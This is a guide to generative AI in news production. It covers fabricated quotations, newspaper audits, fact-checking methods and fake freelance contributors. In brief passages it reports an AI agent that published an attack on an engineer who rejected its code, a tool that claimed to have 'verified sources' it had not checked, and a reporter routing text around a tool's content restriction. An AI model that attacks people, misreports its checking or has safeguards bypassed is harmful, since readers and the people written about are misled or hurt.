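# Generative AI in news production: checking sources, limiting legal risk and protecting audiences

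## How newsrooms use generative AI and how it fails

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction. Familiar examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of it. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, dates automation in journalism back more than fifty years. The older systems mostly fill gaps in a template, for example to turn a table of football results into a short match report, and their errors usually come from the data. A language model composes every sentence afresh, so unlike a template it can produce a false statement, quotation, person or reference as if it were real. The term used here is fabrication; AI researchers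 more often call it hallucination.

AI-generated material is produced substantially by a tool, while AI-assisted material comes from a person who used a tool for part of the job, such as tidying the grammar. The news organisation answers for both. A chatbot cannot hold editorial responsibility, which is the duty of an identified person or company to answer for what a publication publishes.

### How a language model produces text

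A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in its training text. Its predictions are compared with the tokens that really follow, and billions of internal numbers, called parameters, are adjusted to make the predictions slightly better. A later stage of training turns the model into an assistant by rewarding the kinds of answer that people or automatic graders prefer. Only the parameters remain after training, so nobody can look up which document a statement came from, although the model can reproduce some passages that recurred often in its training text.

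When a journalist types a question, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability falls on "Paris", because thousands of documents in the training text say so. If a journalist asks who chaired a particular village council in 1987, the training text may have contained the name once or never. The model still produces probabilities, now spread over many plausible surnames, and the software still picks one. The resulting sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Paris, but no step in this process checks whether it is true. References are especially easy to fabricate because an author, a title and a year follow a regular pattern that a model can fill with invented details.

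Developers train models to respond "I don't know" when they lack an answer, and current models do so far more often than early chatbots did. But a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank rewards guessing.

A 2026 experiment on identifying authors shows that a model's recall depends heavily on exposure. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the writer of an unsigned text without web access, and to give a best answer even when unsure. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, but the figure was under 2% for people it had rated as unknown. More computation helped with people in between. With Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, accuracy on Reddit users it rated slightly familiar rose from 8% to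 38%. The prompt also asked for a confidence figure, and when Fable gave 25% or more, the name was right 87% of the time. An ordinary chatbot answer includes no such figure, so the reader can't tell how likely the name is to be right.

### Tools that search before they answer

Many tools now search the web, a newspaper's archive or a folder of uploaded files before answering. The software gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both, often with links. The main advantage for a newsroom is that somebody can open the link and check the source. A tool that answers from its training alone gives journalists no source to check, and if they ask for one afterwards, it may fabricate that too.

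When a model searches for documents before writing, errors arise in other places. The search can miss the relevant document or return an outdated one. Even when the search finds the right document, the model can misreport it, for example by dropping a "reportedly" or merging two people who share a surname. Researchers count this as hallucination, which they define to include text that is unfaithful to its source as well as text that is false about the world.

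A source document may itself be written by AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that one in ten of 10,000 web pages sampled in July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The share appears to be higher among press releases, which supply a good deal of business news. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports AI text in 48% of the releases that the distributor PR Newswire carried in June 2026, roughly double the rate of a year before. Aerts wrote for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector used for the count and so has an interest in the subject.

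### What newsrooms use it for

The main uses differ in how much the tool adds of its own, and so in what goes wrong.

| Use | What the tool does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns recorded speech into text | Wrong names and numbers; invented words where the sound is poor |
| Document search | Finds passages in court files, leaks or archives | Misses a document, or answers beyond what the passage supports |
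| Summaries | Shortens a report or an article | Loses a qualification; an allegation becomes a fact |
| Translation | Moves a text into another language | Adds assumptions, such as male doctors and female nurses |
| Headlines | Suggests titles for print, search and social media | Promises more than the story contains |
| Drafting | Writes all or part of a story from notes or data | Fabricates quotations, statistics and dates |
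| Images | Makes illustrations or alters photographs | Shows a scene that never took place |
| Synthetic voices | Reads articles aloud or imitates a presenter | Puts words in a real person's mouth |
| Chatbots for readers | Answers questions from the public | Reaches the reader before any editor has seen the answer |

Journalists more often use AI to rework words a person has already produced than to generate new text. Radcliffe's 2025 survey, cited in the newspaper audit described below, found that over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text. The best sample comes from *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, published in November 2025 by the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. Of the 1,004 broadly representative journalists interviewed between August and November 2024, 56% used AI at least weekly,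 and the present figure is very probably higher. News organisations also use AI to distribute news, and many of these uses do not generate anything. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, reports that 62% of news organisations personalise what each reader sees.

Public-facing chatbots seem to be rarer, and the careful ones are narrow in scope. Factchequeado, a fact-checking service for Spanish speakers in the United States, runs Chat Migrante, which draws only on selected official sources and the organisation's own journalism. Staff test it every fortnight. This example comes from the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, a 2026 article for which Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics. The article also cites a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, in which efficiency was the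 most common measure of success with AI, with 42% reporting time saved.

### How much of it reaches print

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Maryland, examined published articles instead of relying on what journalists are willing to report in surveys. It covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The researchers ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text and labels it human-written, mixed or AI-generated. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, about 9% in all.

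The share of flagged articles varied widely. It was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. Weather stories were flagged 27.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for stories on war and conflict. Among articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, the share was 31%. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news stories to be flagged, and many of the flagged pieces were by guests such as senators and chief executives. Of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only 7 had a notice telling readers that AI had made or altered the text.

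The team also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand. They found at least one fabricated or wrong claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. The errors in the AI-generated articles were typically invented quotations, incorrect statistics or misdated events. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the tool, because the flagged articles came disproportionately from small papers, which have fewer people to catch any kind of mistake.

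The 9% figure depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram, and two members of the audit team work for the company that makes it. False alarms cannot explain the result. The team ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot, and it flagged 5, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the audit's 186,507 articles, but it flagged about 17,000. The 9% is more likely to be too low than too high, because Pangram also misses some AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of sources that AI search engines cite, it failed to flag 31.4% of 105 articles from websites known for mass-produced AI text, assuming AI wrote all of them. A newer version missed only about 3% of the benchmark texts that Desai and colleagues used. The newspaper audit covers only American papers whose sites offer automatic feeds,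 and it leans towards local titles. For a mixed article, it cannot distinguish a reporter who had a tool polish two paragraphs from one who had it write them.

No later count replaces the audit's figure. The project's website, AI News Audit (2025), added articles up to 12 June 2026 and moved to a newer detector, but the project did not publish a new overall share. Desai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the audit, ran Pangram over 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, and it labelled 188 of them AI. These articles were used to compare detectors and don't represent American newspapers as a whole, so the result doesn't show that the share has doubled.

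### How a story is normally checked

Newsrooms vary, but in a large one several people work on a story. A reporter interviews people, attends events, reads documents and writes the story. An editor on the desk that commissioned it asks what is missing and, above all, how the reporter knows each thing. A copy editor then checks names, dates, arithmetic and grammar, and often writes the headline. Some stories also go to a standards editor, who rules on matters such as anonymous sources or naming a child. A lawyer reads stories that accuse somebody of something and asks what evidence the paper could show a court.

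The desk editor, the copy editor and the lawyer each make an assumption about where the words came from. The desk editor assumes that the reporter has notes and can answer questions. The copy editor assumes that the facts came through a person who met the source, and looks for mistakes in how they were carried over. The lawyer assumes that there is a recording or a document on file. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told Sharma that thousands of staff make editorial decisions every day, mostly by themselves, and go to a central team when they need support. This referral system works if the person nearest the story notices that something needs a second look.

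Guest contributors and small local papers have less of this protection. Contributors work outside the newsroom's routine, and small papers often have neither a standards editor nor a lawyer on staff. The Maryland team found the most AI text in guest pieces and small local papers.

### What AI strains

A newsroom that publishes work made with the help of generative AI must be able to trace each statement to a real source. The Colombian newspaper *El Espectador* could not have done this for some of its output. AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed there for months, according to Claudia Báez, a member of the working group behind CNTI's briefing. Newsrooms usually address this problem with a source record, a note kept with the story that lists where each statement and quotation came from and who checked it.

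If an AI tool summarises a court hearing and writes "convicted" where the clerk's record has "charged", the defendant can sue the newspaper that prints the summary. Defamation law treats anyone who communicates a statement to a third person as a publisher, so the newspaper counts as one even though software chose the word. Whether it is liable may depend on fault, meaning how careless it was or whether it knew of the error.

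Russell and colleagues found replies in *Dear Annie*, a popular American advice column, that Pangram flagged as AI-generated. Even if such a reply contains nothing false or unlawful, it can fail the person who wrote in about a private problem, because they asked for another person's judgement.

AI-generated text makes it harder to check sources, limit legal risk and protect audiences. It comes without a source, so the reporter has no notes to show a desk editor who asks how they know something, and the lawyer has no evidence on file. Reporters can pass on such text without realising it. The audit cites a *Calexico Chronicle* story that Pangram classified as human-written, although the program flagged a quotation in it about a school grant as AI-generated. Somebody had probably given the reporter the quotation ready-made.

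Generative AI also adds to editors' workload, because it drafts text in minutes but checking that text takes as long as ever. Scroll, an Indian news site, now limits how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review, after its head of AI product, Sannuta Raghu, noticed that reviewers were getting tired. Reviewer fatigue matters because most newsrooms' safeguards depend on human review, in which a named person checks the output and can change or stop it.

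AI-generated drafts look finished, which makes their weak points harder to spot. In a rushed human draft, editors learn to check the clumsy sentence where the reporter was unsure or the gap where a figure should go. AI prose is even throughout, so it lacks these signs. Veronika Macurova Krizova, the responsible AI officer at Czech Television, told Reuters Institute author Sharma how easy it is to end up with an almost complete piece without opening the citations. Sharma also describes three studies with 1,372 participants in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School measured a similar effect. Participants adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and their confidence rose anyway.

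## Checking facts and quotations that come from an AI tool

An AI draft doesn't show which sentences are wrong, so a journalist has to check each one against a source outside the tool. The journalist treats the output as a tip, splits it into claims, opens the original source for each claim, matches quotations word for word, enters the result in the source record and deletes anything nobody can trace. The same few shortcuts recur in *AI in journalism*, Tobitt's (2026) running list of AI errors in the media for the British trade publication Press Gazette.

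### Treat the output as a tip

AI output has the same standing as a tip, which is information that nobody has confirmed. If a stranger rings to allege that a councillor took a bribe, the newspaper can't print the allegation, but the reporter now knows which contracts to look up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* classes AI output as "unvetted source material", and OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, publishes no information from AI until a person has checked it.

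At this stage, the reporter decides whether the tool will save any work. It usually will for finding the pages of a 4,000-page court file that mention one company, because the reporter then has only those pages to read. It saves little for finding out what a politician said in a speech with a published transcript, because the reporter has to open the transcript anyway.

Whoever runs the tool should also check what went into it. In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about a report from Denmark's Economic Council comparing the cost of purifying drinking water with that of banning pesticide spraying. For one section, the reporter used a tool meant to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article, but according to Tobitt, the tool ran without that article. It still produced expert quotations, because a language model can generate text from the instruction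 alone.

A journalist at another newspaper, Information, searched for the three professors in the Berlingske story and could not find two of them. The third, Hans Estrup Andersen, is a real researcher, but he had never spoken to Berlingske. The story placed him at the Technical University of Denmark, while B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) places him at Aalborg University. The Berlingske reporter could have caught the problem early by checking that the earlier article was among the tool's inputs, or that a detail from the article's last paragraph appeared in the summary.

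A newsroom's approval of an AI tool is not evidence that a particular answer is right, though people often trust a tool for that reason. Approval usually means that the tool keeps documents private and suits a certain kind of task. Berlingske's tool was an internal one, according to its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, quoted in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026).

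Asking the tool whether it has checked its facts doesn't help either, because a model can generate a claim that it has verified them whether or not anyone has. In April 2026 the website Space Daily published an article that opened with a sentence left over from the AI tool: "Now I have all the verified sources I need."

### Split it into claims

A sentence often contains several claims, some true and some false. According to the technology blog Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the *New York Times* quoted Poilievre on 14 April 2026 about members of parliament who switch parties. The *Times* reported that he leads Canada's Conservative Party, that he objects to the switching, that he had spoken about it in a March speech, and that he had used certain words, including "turncoats". The first two claims were true, but the newspaper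 later had to replace both the quoted words and the date. An editor who asks only whether the passage sounds like Poilievre checks his objection but not the wording or the date.

Few desks have time to check every claim with equal care, so quotations, names, numbers, dates and accusations against a person come first, and background that any encyclopaedia would confirm comes last. This order fits the errors that the Maryland audit typically found in AI-generated articles.

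People under pressure tend to check only what looks odd. This fails with AI text because its invented details look ordinary. The two professors nobody could find had common Danish names, Lars Mogensen and Anne Kjær Nielsen, and Berlingske placed them at real universities.

### Open the original for each claim

The original source is the recording, transcript, document, dataset or person that the claim depends on. *NewsBench* (2026), a method for scoring AI answers about the news, sorts sources into six types (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial and informal) and separately flags state-controlled news outlets. These categories are useful for deciding how good a source is. A reporter should get as close to a primary source as the deadline allows. If only another outlet's article is available, the story should name that outlet so that readers know where the claim comes from.

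Reporters need to check some claims by phone. *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) mentions a reporter whom the *Wisconsin State Journal* dismissed after AI invented a business, its owner and a quotation from the owner in one of her stories. Trying to call the business would have exposed the error.

The shortcut is to accept a substitute for the original source, such as the extract the tool displays, a search engine's AI summary or a matching answer from a second chatbot. In May 2025, the Danish newspaper Politiken published a feature about an author with a fact box that contained false claims about his prizes and books. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said that somebody had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own fact-box tool, which draws on its archive, and that nobody had checked the result. In the correction under the article, Politiken instead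 linked the errors to tests of its archive-based tools and admitted that the required human check had failed. By both accounts, nobody compared the box with a publisher's catalogue or the prize-givers' own lists.

The archive tool alone would probably not have been enough. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reported that a tool drawing on Politico's own journalism had produced garbled and invented material, including a lobbying campaign by a nonexistent basket-weavers' guild. Bloomberg publishes AI summaries of its own articles, one of the narrowest tasks a newsroom can set. Yet The Washington Times (2025) lists several that Bloomberg withdrew, including one that wrongly described the United Steelworkers union as opposing a mill owner's plans. Bloomberg said that 99% of its summaries met its standards. Even at that rate, a newsroom that ran a hundred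 summaries a day would publish one faulty summary daily on average.

A checker comparing AI output with the original can look for the errors listed in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, based the list on its own tests of AI assistants. It includes fabrication, unfaithful use of a source, outdated information, events in the wrong order, wrong causes, and findings stretched beyond their scope.

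Outdated information is the easiest of these errors to miss, because old pages seem to confirm it. *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, in The News International, reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death. Thousands of genuine articles published while he was alive describe him as pope, so the checker has to note the date of the original as well as its contents.

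### Match quotations word for word

Readers expect words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own. The *New York Times* published a false quotation from Poilievre after an AI tool summarised his views and presented the summary as his words. In the false version, he told the "turncoats" to resign that night and fight a by-election the next day. In the April speech that the paper now quotes, he instead said that constituents should be able to petition to remove members who switch parties. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces the editors' note, in which the *Times* says that Poilievre did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech. Searching the speech for "turncoat" would have revealed the error. The false quotation appeared in print on page A7 and stayed on the website for 17 days.

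A reporter can make the same mistake without asking for a summary. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica covered an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, that had published an attack on the software engineer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. The reporter, Benj Edwards, asked an experimental tool based on Claude Code to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog. By his account, a content restriction stopped the tool because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his outline. He was ill at the time, and he moved the lines into the article as quotations without checking them against the blog.

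Shambaugh spotted the AI-generated quotes himself. He had spoken to several reporters, but said in a statement reproduced by Techdirt that Ars Technica had not contacted him. Ars Technica published the story on 13 February and took it down two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

By the time Edwards wrote the paragraph, the AI text was in his notes, where reporters expect to find text they copied themselves. A simple precaution is to keep AI output in a separate file and copy quotations only from the original source.

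Ars Technica has since gone further with a revised rule that forbids reporters to use AI tools to generate, extract or summarise anything a story attributes to a named source. The ban covers paraphrases and descriptions of a person's views as well as direct quotations. Attributed material must come from the reporter's own work with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents.

The word "extract" is important because Edwards had not asked for a draft, so a ban on AI-written articles would not have prevented his mistake. However, the rule also denies a reporter with six hours of recorded interviews a quick way to collect the best lines. A looser rule would let the tool give the minute at which somebody discussed a subject, provided that the reporter then listened and typed out the words. People could disagree about whether the Ars Technica wording allows that. The looser rule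 depends on reporters listening every time, including when they are ill and running late.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and former head of the publisher Mediahuis in Ireland, relied on ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini summaries of reports when writing his blog about journalism. In March 2026 NRC published an investigation by Menno van den Bos, who found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts. Vandermeersch apologised for putting words in people's mouths and said he should have presented the quotations as paraphrases.

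Turning the false quotations into paraphrases would not have fixed them, because a paraphrase needs an original as much as a quotation does. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is by one of eight people misquoted in a single post about a special issue on the future of journalism. None of the eight appeared in the issue. The author searched for any occasion on which they might have talked about "immersive knowledge", as the post claimed, and found none. Without the quotation marks, the post would still have attributed to eight people opinions they had never expressed.

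Berlingske's article shows that searching for a quotation's exact words can mislead a checker. It quoted the Economic Council's report as stating that purification would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban. The last eighteen words of the Danish quotation are identical to the report's, so a checker who searched for them would have found a match. But the same sentence in the report also says that this holds despite uncertainty about both estimates, and the quotation left out that qualification without marking the omission. A checker has to compare the whole quotation with the source and then read the sentences on either side.

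When a quotation does not match the source, the journalist can use the exact words, shorten them and mark the omission, or read the original and paraphrase it. The checker should compare a translated quotation with the original, because a fluent English sentence may misstate what the speaker said in Danish.

### Enter the result in the source record

A source record can be a spreadsheet, comments beside the draft, or footnotes that the copy editor removes before publication. The format matters less than when the record is filled in, because people who do it afterwards tend to write down where a fact probably came from. If they paste in the tool's list of links, the record may include pages that nobody has opened.

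A record for part of Berlingske's article might have looked like this. Its findings came out after publication, and the initials are invented.

| Statement in the draft | How it reached the draft | What the original shows | Result | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report weighs purification against a spraying ban | Reporter read the report | Economic Council report, relevant page noted | Keep | MK |
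| Quotation from the report: purification must become very cheap | AI tool | Same report; the quotation omits "despite uncertainty" about both estimates | Replace with the full wording | MK |
| Quotation from Prof. Hans Estrup Andersen, Technical University of Denmark | AI summariser, source article missing | Works at Aalborg University; gave Berlingske no interview | Delete | JL |
| Quotation from Prof. Lars Mogensen, Aarhus University | AI summariser, source article missing | No such professor found | Delete | JL |

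Newsrooms are most likely to leave out the second column, which is useful when something goes wrong later. If a tool is found to have failed on one story, an editor can sort the records by tool and find every other statement it supplied. Berlingske had to hire an outside consultant to review everything the suspended reporter had published since the start of the year. *Berlingske-journalist får komme tilbake på jobb* (Greger, 2026) reports that the consultant found small errors in four more articles, none of them connected with AI, and that the reporter returned to work in June.

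The desk editor and the lawyer can also check the record. A blank cell clearly shows errors that they would miss if they had only the finished text.

### Delete what nobody can trace

A journalist has to cut a claim that can't be traced to an original source, even if it is probably true. Before cutting it, the journalist can look for another source or ask the person concerned, and a good tip often leads to better material than the tool supplied. If the story depends on the claim, the story has to wait. Berlingske cut seven paragraphs only after publication.

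Adding "reportedly" or "experts believe" to an AI tool's unsourced claim misleads readers, because nobody reported it and there is no expert. Neither phrase is a reliable defence if the person the claim is about sues. A contributor whom nobody at the paper has met may not be real, and a complete source record won't settle that if the contributor made up the sources too.

### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

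Checking takes time, and the case for it depends partly on how often the tools are wrong. In an early and much-quoted study from March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrongly. Those models are now obsolete and the result is dated, but according to CJR's piece on Vandermeersch, which the Tow Center published a year later, the citation problem was not improving.

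The largest study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025. Public broadcasters, 22 of them in 18 countries and working in 14 languages, put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and professional journalists judged the answers. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About a third had serious sourcing faults, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major errors of accuracy (EBU, 2025).

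Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing trouble, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because assistants compete with them for audiences and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. But their journalists were judging how assistants had handled the reporting of the journalists' own organisations, which they knew better than an outside panel would.

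The assistants were already improving. The BBC had run a first study alone earlier in 2025, and the EBU and BBC found that the share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The Polish readership-research body PBC repeated the exercise in Polish and presented its results in January 2026. *How artificial intelligence misrepresents the news. PBC analysis* (Markowska, 2026) reports a significant error in 46% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 27%, and fabricated or outdated information in 19%, which are almost the same as the EBU's figures.

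Newer models are more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a May 2026 study of six chatbots, Gemini 3 Pro ranked third, with 93.7% of news questions answered correctly, and GPT-5 ranked fifth, with 85.0%. The study measured only whether answers were correct, while the EBU also counted faults such as bad sourcing, so comparing the two results overstates the progress.

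Developers have since released stronger models, which probably answer such questions more accurately. The experiment by Desai and colleagues showed that models are less reliable on obscure people, who appear often in local news.

Even the higher of those two scores leaves many errors to catch. If one answer in sixteen is wrong and the errors are independent, a reporter who uses ten answers without checking them has a roughly even chance of publishing at least one mistake.

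A stronger model cannot make up for a source it isn't allowed to read. After Quebec's October 2026 election, a McGill University political scientist told Canadian MPs that chatbots had given many voters false information. The researcher said this happened because Quebec's news outlets block chatbots from their content, according to Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*.

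### Whether linked citations solve the problem

Most assistants now attach links to their answers, but a link doesn't show that an answer has been checked. The May 2026 study compared how often six models gave links with how accurate they were. Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third for accuracy. GPT-5 gave them second most often, in 97.8%, but ranked fifth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance.

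With only six models, however, the correlation would have needed to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate link. It does show that a newsroom can't pick an accurate assistant by counting its citations.

Citation quality scores have a similar limit. *NewsBench* rates an answer's sources by their type and by whether a state controls the outlet, and it excludes answers that cite no sources. An assistant could therefore score well by citing government documents that do not contain the statement in question. The cited page may also be machine-written.

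Links in an AI tool's answer save time because they give the checker a place to start. But a link may lead to a page that no longer exists, a page on the right subject that lacks the claim, or a copy of an article from somewhere else. The checker finds out by opening the link and searching the page for the specific name, number or phrase. The page's address belongs in the source record's column for the original only after somebody has read the claim on that page.

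### Whether software can do the checking

An automated fact-checker splits a draft into claims, searches for evidence on each and marks the ones that seem wrong. The American news company Axios wants its editing tool, Axiomizer, to do this. Carlos Cunha, the company's standards editor, created the tool, which already suggests sharper sentences, tidies grammar and helps reporters follow the house format. Eileen O'Reilly, the company's head of standards and AI practices, told CJR in July 2026 that Axiomizer cannot check facts yet. In tests it misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong, but she said Axios was getting much closer.

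Because the tool misses some errors, a story it doesn't flag can still contain mistakes. False alarms take time to check, and if there are many of them, reporters stop reading the warnings or change something that was right.

Suppose a draft contains 40 claims, 2 of them false, and an automated checker catches 90% of false claims but wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average it will flag about four claims, about two of which are true, and it will miss at least one false claim in roughly one such draft in five. The tool is useful as a second check after a person has gone through the claims, but it cannot replace that person.

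A newsroom that wants to use such software can test its accuracy first. *NewsBench* used GPT-5.2 to judge sources, but calibrated it on about 230 expert-labelled examples and then evaluated it on about 150 new ones. An editor can run a similar test with the newspaper's published corrections, by putting the uncorrected versions of a hundred old stories through the checker and counting how many of the known errors it finds and how many correct sentences it flags.

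## Checking contributors, experts and images from outside the newsroom

An editor who takes work from outside the newsroom has to check the contributor as well as the copy, including whether the person exists, whether the name is theirs and whether they did the reporting. Outside experts and pictures need the same scrutiny.

Editors used to judge strangers by their writing. Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local, a Toronto magazine, built his career on good pitches, the short proposals freelancers send to editors. He now reads pitches knowing that they may have nothing to do with the people who sent them.

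### What each check shows and costs

The times below are rough estimates for one contributor or one picture.

| Check | What it can show | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | A person exists and knows the story | 15 minutes, plus arranging it | A real person can use a false name, and software can alter a face on a live call |
| Meeting in person | The same, with less room for trickery | Half a day, perhaps a train fare | Shuts out anyone who lives far away |
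| Payment details | The name on the invoice or account matches the byline | A few minutes | Often comes after publication; honest writers may use pen names |
| Contact with people quoted | The interviews took place | Ten minutes each, plus waiting | The contributor may supply false numbers |
| Earlier editors | Somebody has worked with the writer | One email each | The earlier editor may have been fooled too |
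| Reverse image search | Earlier copies of a picture exist | A minute | A newly generated image has no earlier copies |
| Original uploader | Who took the picture, where and when | Minutes to days | The uploader may not reply, or may have altered it |

Most of these checks depend on the editor finding the contact details independently, because a mobile number given for a source in a freelancer's draft may ring the freelancer's own phone. To check that a doctor works at a hospital, for example, the editor can call the hospital's switchboard.

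### Writers who do not exist

In May 2025 the technology magazine Wired published an article by "Margaux Blanchard" about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft. Press Gazette reported that it quoted several people who do not appear to exist. Wired took the article down soon after publication because of an odd request about payment. It later admitted that the piece had not received the proper fact-check or the senior edit that a first-time contributor should generally get, according to Tobitt. Trying to contact the newlyweds could have exposed the problem before publication.

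Blanchard's articles elsewhere stayed online until August, when Press Gazette asked about them. Jacob Furedi, who edits the newsletter Dispatch, had raised the alarm after receiving a Blanchard pitch about Gravemont, "a decommissioned mining town in rural Colorado" that supposedly trained death investigators in secret. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* describes how the idea appealed to him until he looked for more detail. The town did not exist, which an editor can check quickly on a map.

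The magazine Index on Censorship published a Blanchard piece about journalists in Guatemala and described the writer as a freelancer covering human rights. None of the other Blanchard articles that Press Gazette catalogued were about human rights. Reading a contributor's earlier work takes perhaps half an hour, and here it would have revealed the mismatch.

The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, caught an impostor in April 2026 when the name on an invoice did not match the byline on a column it had already published. The opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, then tried the social media links in the writer's email signature and found that all of them were dead or had never existed. He also searched for the writer's name together with a company on the CV, and found another editor who had already seen through the same person. Both checks would have taken minutes before publication. Edwards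 pulled three more columns he had planned to run.

Calling the people quoted is slower, but it checks both the contributor and the reporting. Hune-Brown had accepted a pitch about private medicine that "Victoria Goldiee" sent in response to The Local's open call for ideas. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed told him that they had never spoken. He contacted people quoted in her published work, and they also denied speaking to her. The Guardian, the design magazine Dwell and two other publications then removed her articles.

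Editors at The Grind, another Toronto magazine, had to delay a food issue in June 2025 because they strongly suspected that AI had written seven of the articles they had commissioned. When challenged, some of the writers supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for their interviewees. One writer, who was outside Canada, had described the interiors of two local restaurants and included direct quotations, but admitted that the places were "fictional composites". An editor in Toronto could have checked in person whether the restaurants existed.

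### Impostors who borrow a real name

In 2026 somebody used the name of Caroline Williams, a British science journalist, to sell a story to the news section of the journal *Science*. The journal published it on 19 June and removed it on 16 September (Cutts, 2026, *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*). John Travis, the managing news editor, told Columbia Journalism Review (*Fake Caroline*, 2026) that his team and the sources in the piece had dealt with the writer only by email.

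Several of the checks in the table would have failed here. The portfolio was genuine because it was Williams's own, and an earlier editor would have praised her. *Science* paid the impostor, so nobody spotted a problem in the payment details. The article was accurate, but two of its quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. A search for those quotations would have raised doubts, and a message to Williams at an address the editors had found themselves would have revealed the impersonation.

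The impostor also wrote to scientists whom Williams had known for years. The tone of the emails confused one of them, but the approach mostly worked. *Nature* received a pitch in August, and two experienced editors there exchanged several rounds of messages with the impostor before they became suspicious, although one of them knew Williams personally. If a colleague feels that an email sounds wrong, it is worth phoning the supposed sender, which takes little effort when somebody in the office already has the number.

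A call is more useful if the editor asks about the story. Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine *Undark* and wrote the *Columbia Journalism Review* article, received an elaborate pitch about a 1966 American scheme that drafted men with low test scores into the Vietnam War. The writer avoided a video meeting but, after much insistence, agreed to a voice call. Zeller and his colleagues spoke to a young woman, perhaps a child, who told them she was in Pakistan and did not know the material in her own pitch. She had already published stories elsewhere.

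A contributor who agrees to a video call hasn't proved anything until the call happens. An editor at The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, was almost certain that the sender of a flurry of pitches didn't intend to do serious journalism, yet the sender agreed to a video call.

### When one publication vouches for the next

"Daniel Robson" wrote for several Canadian websites. His biography at Policy Options, a public policy magazine, called him an independent Canadian journalist specialising in extremism, terrorism and crime. An editor elsewhere who found that page could reasonably have taken it as proof that someone had checked his identity. In September 2026 Policy Options (2026) removed an article because it could not resolve concerns about who he was. Policy Options' *Daniel Robson* (2026), the notice that replaced the biography, says the magazine could not independently verify his identity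 or the details he had supplied.

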